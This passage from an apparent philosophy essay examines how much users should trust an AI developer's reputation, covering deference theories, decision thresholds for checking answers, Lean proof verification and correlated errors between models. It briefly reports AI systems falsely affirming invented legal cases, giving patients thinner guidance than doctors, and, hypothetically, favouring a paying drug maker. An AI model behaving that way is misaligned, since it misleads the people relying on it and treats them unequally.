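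Lackey also worries about people in bad communities. Once Alec, the sect member, lets his guru's word replace his own reasons, nothing he works out for himself can count against the guru. Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, holds that people can ultimately test a belief only by seeing whether it survives conscientious reflection on everything else in their minds. Alec's own reasons can then still count when he asks whether the guru deserves authority at all. But her critics point out that people can resolve a conflict between their beliefs in more than one way. They imagine a father who can't accept strong evidence that his son died in a war. He could restore harmony among his beliefs by giving up whatever conflicts with his hope, and an admirer of an AI company could likewise dismiss every bad test result. Zagzebski answers that only the most conscientious resolution is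 rational, but concedes that it isn't always clear which one that is.

On both views, the developer's name matters when the user decides whether the assistant is an authority. The company probably has no opinion of its own about her two medicines, so its name can only help her judge whether the assistant is more reliable than she is.

### An AI model as an authority

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the total evidence view to AI. Lange argues that some AI systems are "artificial epistemic authorities" because they are much more reliable than their users in some subject, whether or not they have beliefs. Preemption looks especially attractive for such systems, since they don't get tired and some make fewer mistakes than human experts. But Lange thinks that three familiar objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is a machine:

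- The user may assume that such a successful system has already considered everything she knows.
- AI systems can shape what people read without their noticing, and give few signs of having gone wrong, so people may never discover that they are relying on a bad source.
- A doctor who abandons her own reasoning for an unexplained verdict has no other reasoning to put in its place.

Lange therefore proposes that users treat an AI authority's output as a contributory reason. They should withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

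- The question lies outside the subject in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise, they should defer. Lange argues that this keeps human experts in practice, because they have to stay alert for these situations. It also gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral or political values, and it explains why distrust of an unproven system can be rational.

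The rule is closer to preemption than Lange suggests. If none of the four situations applies, the user defers, and a hunch that should have lowered her confidence from 88% to 83% has no effect. The objection about abandoned reasoning has little force for the user with the bad back, who didn't know any pharmacology to reason from. Lange's claim that AI systems don't show hesitation is now too strong, since in Kelly and colleagues' test, Anthropic's models often expressed doubt or offered alternatives when they were wrong.

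The four situations are still a good guide to when people should stop deferring to an authority. Lange also thinks few current systems qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system needs sustained accuracy in its subject, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to notice when they should stop deferring. A developer's good reputation is indirect evidence of accuracy, but it doesn't provide the other two.

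### Reasons to stop relying on the name

If an assistant says two medicines can be taken together, a pharmacist's warning that they clash is evidence that the answer is wrong. News that the assistant runs on an outdated model is only a reason to trust the answer less. At least four defeaters, or reasons for doubt, should cancel or greatly reduce a user's reliance on the developer's name.

An answer may conflict with something she already knows. Suppose her doctor once told her not to take this painkiller with her blood pressure tablets, and such advice is right 98% of the time. The assistant's "yes" started with odds of about 7.6 to 1 in its favour, but the doctor's advice has odds of 49 to 1 against it. If the two sources err independently, the chance that the "yes" is right falls to about 13%. No plausible reputation for the developer could outweigh the doctor's advice. If the doctor knew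 about her weak kidneys, the advice also drew on evidence that the assistant lacked.

A developer's models may have a known weakness in a subject, which is a reason to trust their answers on it less. In the Thai test, all three chatbots did poorly on herbal supplements. Someone who asks one of them about St John's wort should start from its record on supplements, however good its developer's overall record is. A reputation earned with one product can also be a poor guide to another. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) discusses an example from law. Researchers tested AI tools sold under the names Lexis, Westlaw and Practical Law, which lawyers know well from ordinary legal research. The tools invented sources, or cited real ones that didn't support the claim, in 17% to 33% of queries.

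The developer may also have an interest in the answer. Suppose an assistant recommends painkiller A 95% of the time when A is better than painkiller B. If the assistant is impartial, it also recommends A 5% of the time when B is better, so a recommendation of A has a likelihood ratio of 19. If a payment from A's maker raises that 5% to 60%, the ratio falls to 1.6. A recommendation of B still has a ratio of 8, because it goes against the developer's interest. So the user should discount answers that suit the company much more than answers that don't.

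Finally, the developer may have changed the model. The old version's record is evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two are alike. Suppose the old version got 95% of drug questions right, and the user thinks there is an 80% chance that the new one is equally good and a 20% chance that it gets only 85% right. She should then expect the new version to get 93% right. If she knows nothing about how the developer manages changes, she should expect less.

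Users who rely on the name alone will often miss these last three defeaters, because the name stays the same when the subject, the company's interests or the version changes.

### When a check is worth its cost

The user could call a pharmacist, who we assume would catch any error, but that takes time. Let *k* be the value of that time, and *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer. Without the call, her expected loss is (1 − accuracy) × *L*, so she should skip the call if this is below *k*. Suppose accuracy is 88.3% and *k* is 2. If *L* is 10, her expected loss is 1.17, and she should skip the call. If *L* is 1,000, her expected loss is 117, and she should make it.

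She breaks even when the loss equals *k* / (1 − accuracy). The table shows this point for a check that costs 2.

| What the user knows | Expected accuracy | Loss above which she should check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the developer | 85.0% | 13.3 |
| The developer is well regarded | 88.3% | 17.1 |
| This version got 95% right on this subject | 95.0% | 40 |
| This version got 99% right on this subject | 99.0% | 200 |

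The developer's reputation therefore changes her decision only if the loss from a wrong answer is between 13.3 and 17.1. Below that range she should skip the check even if she has never heard of the developer, and above it she should check even if the developer is famous.

Her own hunch can matter in the same narrow range. If a wrong answer would mean a loss of 15, the expected loss at 88.3% accuracy is 1.75, and she should skip the check. But if her hunch conflicts with the model's answer and her confidence falls to 83%, the expected loss rises to about 2.5 and she should ring the pharmacist, whereas under preemption she would have to ignore the hunch.

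The loss also depends on what the assistant answered. A wrong "yes" could damage her kidneys, while a wrong "no" would leave her with a night of back pain. So she may reasonably accept a "no" at once but check a "yes". Few real checks catch every error. One that catches only half of them is worth half as much, so the break-even loss at 88.3% accuracy doubles to about 34. Someone with far more than that to lose should look for a better check.

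### Whether stakes change what she may believe

The formula covers what the user should do. Philosophers disagree about whether the stakes also affect what she knows or is justified in believing, as in the case of the bank customer with an important deposit.

Defenders of "pragmatic encroachment", including Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, hold that someone who knows something can reasonably act on it. If the user knew that the combination was safe, she could reasonably take the painkiller without further enquiry. With her kidneys at risk, she can't, so she doesn't know that it's safe. On this view, higher stakes raise the standard that her evidence has to meet, but the benefits of believing something still don't count as evidence for it.

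Opponents reply that probability already explains why she should check, because a 12% chance of error is too high when her kidneys are at risk. They also object that encroachment makes knowledge depend on the wrong things. Suppose a neighbour reads the same answer out of curiosity. He has nothing to lose, so he might know that the combination is safe while the user, who has the same evidence, doesn't. Fantl and McGrath accept such consequences to keep knowledge useful as a guide to action.

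The user can avoid most of this dispute by thinking in degrees of confidence. Both sides can agree that she should be 88.3% confident and should check before acting. They disagree about whether her belief counts as justified before she checks.

Karnatak and colleagues' framework, published in August 2026, covers high-stakes professional work, including medicine and law. It asks what an AI system must provide, besides accuracy, for someone to have adequate grounds for relying on a particular answer. The three conditions are:

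- humility, which means showing users where the system's competence ends and what to do about it
- access, which means letting them inspect, question and challenge the basis of an answer
- resistance to epistemic injustice, which means not giving people's knowledge or needs less weight because of who they are

A developer's reputation isn't one of the three requirements. A system has to meet all of them, and doing very well on one can't make up for failing another.

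The framework reveals problems that accuracy scores can miss. The lawyers fined by a judge for citing invented cases had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were. A system that expresses uncertainty in its first answer can therefore still fail if it drops the warning when asked again. Karnatak and colleagues also describe IatroBench, which presented the same clinical problems to five models as coming from either a patient or a doctor. The models gave more complete guidance when the question appeared to come from a doctor. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed advice on safely reducing a dose, while a patient with the same problem received only a referral. A developer could therefore gain a good medical reputation from tests phrased as a doctor would phrase them, and the user with the bad back might still get a less useful answer.

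The conditions seem too demanding as strict requirements. A patient can reasonably rely on a well-tested blood pressure monitor even though she can't inspect it or argue with it. The framework also lets context determine how much humility or access is enough. But its distinction between three kinds of deference is useful. People may defer because it is easiest, because they have reliable signs that an answer is sound, or because they have misleading ones. A developer's famous name can become a misleading sign if users take it as evidence that the model is accurate on a subject where nobody has tested it.

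### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a check can sometimes make the developer's name unnecessary. Lean is a programming language in which people can write a proof so that a small program, called the kernel, verifies each step. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally verify every result. Once the kernel accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether the proof came from a famous company or an unknown student.

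On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on.

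All 722 manuscripts carried the same developer's name, so the name couldn't help a reader pick out the three faulty ones. Checking the proofs in Lean could have, because its kernel would have rejected the faulty argument. The withdrawals also show how one error can spread. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which examines 38 groups of manuscripts from the release, notes that some rely on unverified results in other manuscripts.

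But Lean verifies only the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the claim in the paper. Xena gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows all the numbers to be zero. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. In one paper, the main theorem is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that three researchers argue that parts of OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof don't match the Lean version. That is a separate question from whether the written proof is correct.

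Experts make such mistakes too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that people had written in Lean and reviewed. AI models then audited the statements and found mistakes in 11. Running the check can also be difficult. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the blog's author couldn't compile the 13 million lines of code until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Most readers will therefore have to trust whoever ran the code and read the statement, but they no longer have to trust the developer's opinion of its own proof.

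OpenAI had given readers more to check in a smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which its model formalised all ten arguments in Lean. Someone who had confirmed that the ten formal statements matched the papers would have had little need to rely on the company's reputation.

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) shows the difference between judging a proof by its source and checking it. Its author sent a long proof to a number theory journal. The reviewer didn't look for an error, explaining that claimed proofs of that problem almost always contain a hidden one and that this paper was unlikely to be the exception. It was sensible to judge the paper by the record of similar claims, and the proof was indeed incomplete, but only Lean showed the author exactly where it stopped.

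Medicine has no kernel, but a good reference work can make the developer's name almost irrelevant. Suppose a drug-interaction database is right 99% of the time, makes its errors independently of the assistant, and agrees that the combination is safe. The user should then be 99.87% confident if the developer is well regarded and 99.82% confident if she knows nothing about it. The developer's good name now adds only about 0.05 percentage points to her confidence, down from 3.3 before she checked the database.

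### What a second developer's agreement is worth

Asking a second company's assistant is easier than finding a pharmacist, but agreement between the two assistants is weaker evidence than it would be if they erred independently. AI models tend to make the same mistakes, partly because developers use similar training data and methods.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Being built by the same company raised this rate by only about 2 percentage points, and by about 7 in a larger set of 349 models. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. So although the leading models of two admired developers make fewer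 mistakes, they may share many of them.

Other kinds of question give similar results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 forecasting questions. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate rough quantities and found that they erred on the same items in the same direction. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that confident errors recurred across providers more often than chance would predict.

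Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that shows what such correlations do. If two models have error rates *p₁* and *p₂*, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose each of two assistants is right 88.3% of the time on yes-or-no questions about medicines, and both answer "yes". The table shows how likely that answer is to be right.

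| Correlation between their errors | Chance that both are wrong | Chance that a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 98.3% |
| 0.26 | 4.0% | 95.2% |
| 0.36 | 5.1% | 94.2% |
| 0.77 | 9.3% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 11.7% | 88.3% |

Using readings of models' internal activity on true-or-false claims, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.26 between models from different families and 0.36 between models from the same family. If the figures hold for medicines, a second developer's agreement raises the user's confidence by about 7 points, twice as much as the first developer's reputation did. But a second model from the same family would provide most of that gain. In their data, pairing models across families only slightly reduced how often both accepted a false claim, from 9.8% to 8.9%. The forecasting figure of 0.77 measures how far off the forecasts were, so it may not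 apply to yes-or-no answers. If it did, agreement would add only about 2 points.

Disagreement can be more useful. If two equally accurate assistants give opposite answers, each has a 50% chance of being right, and the user should ring the pharmacist whenever the loss from a wrong answer would exceed 4. Such disagreement is also one of Lange's four reasons for withholding deference.

Adding more models eventually stops helping. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and points out that choosing among models can't give a right answer if all of them are wrong. They were all wrong on some open-ended questions in mathematics, coding and science, and more often than the correlations between pairs of models had suggested. This hardly ever happened when the same science questions came with a list of possible answers.

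Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that requires no expertise, which is to ask a model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. In the models' text answers, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted. The user could ask in one chat whether her two medicines are safe together and in another whether they are dangerous together. If the assistant answers "yes" both times, she should stop relying on it for this question. But an assistant that wrongly says the combination is safe and wrongly denies that it is dangerous will pass the check.
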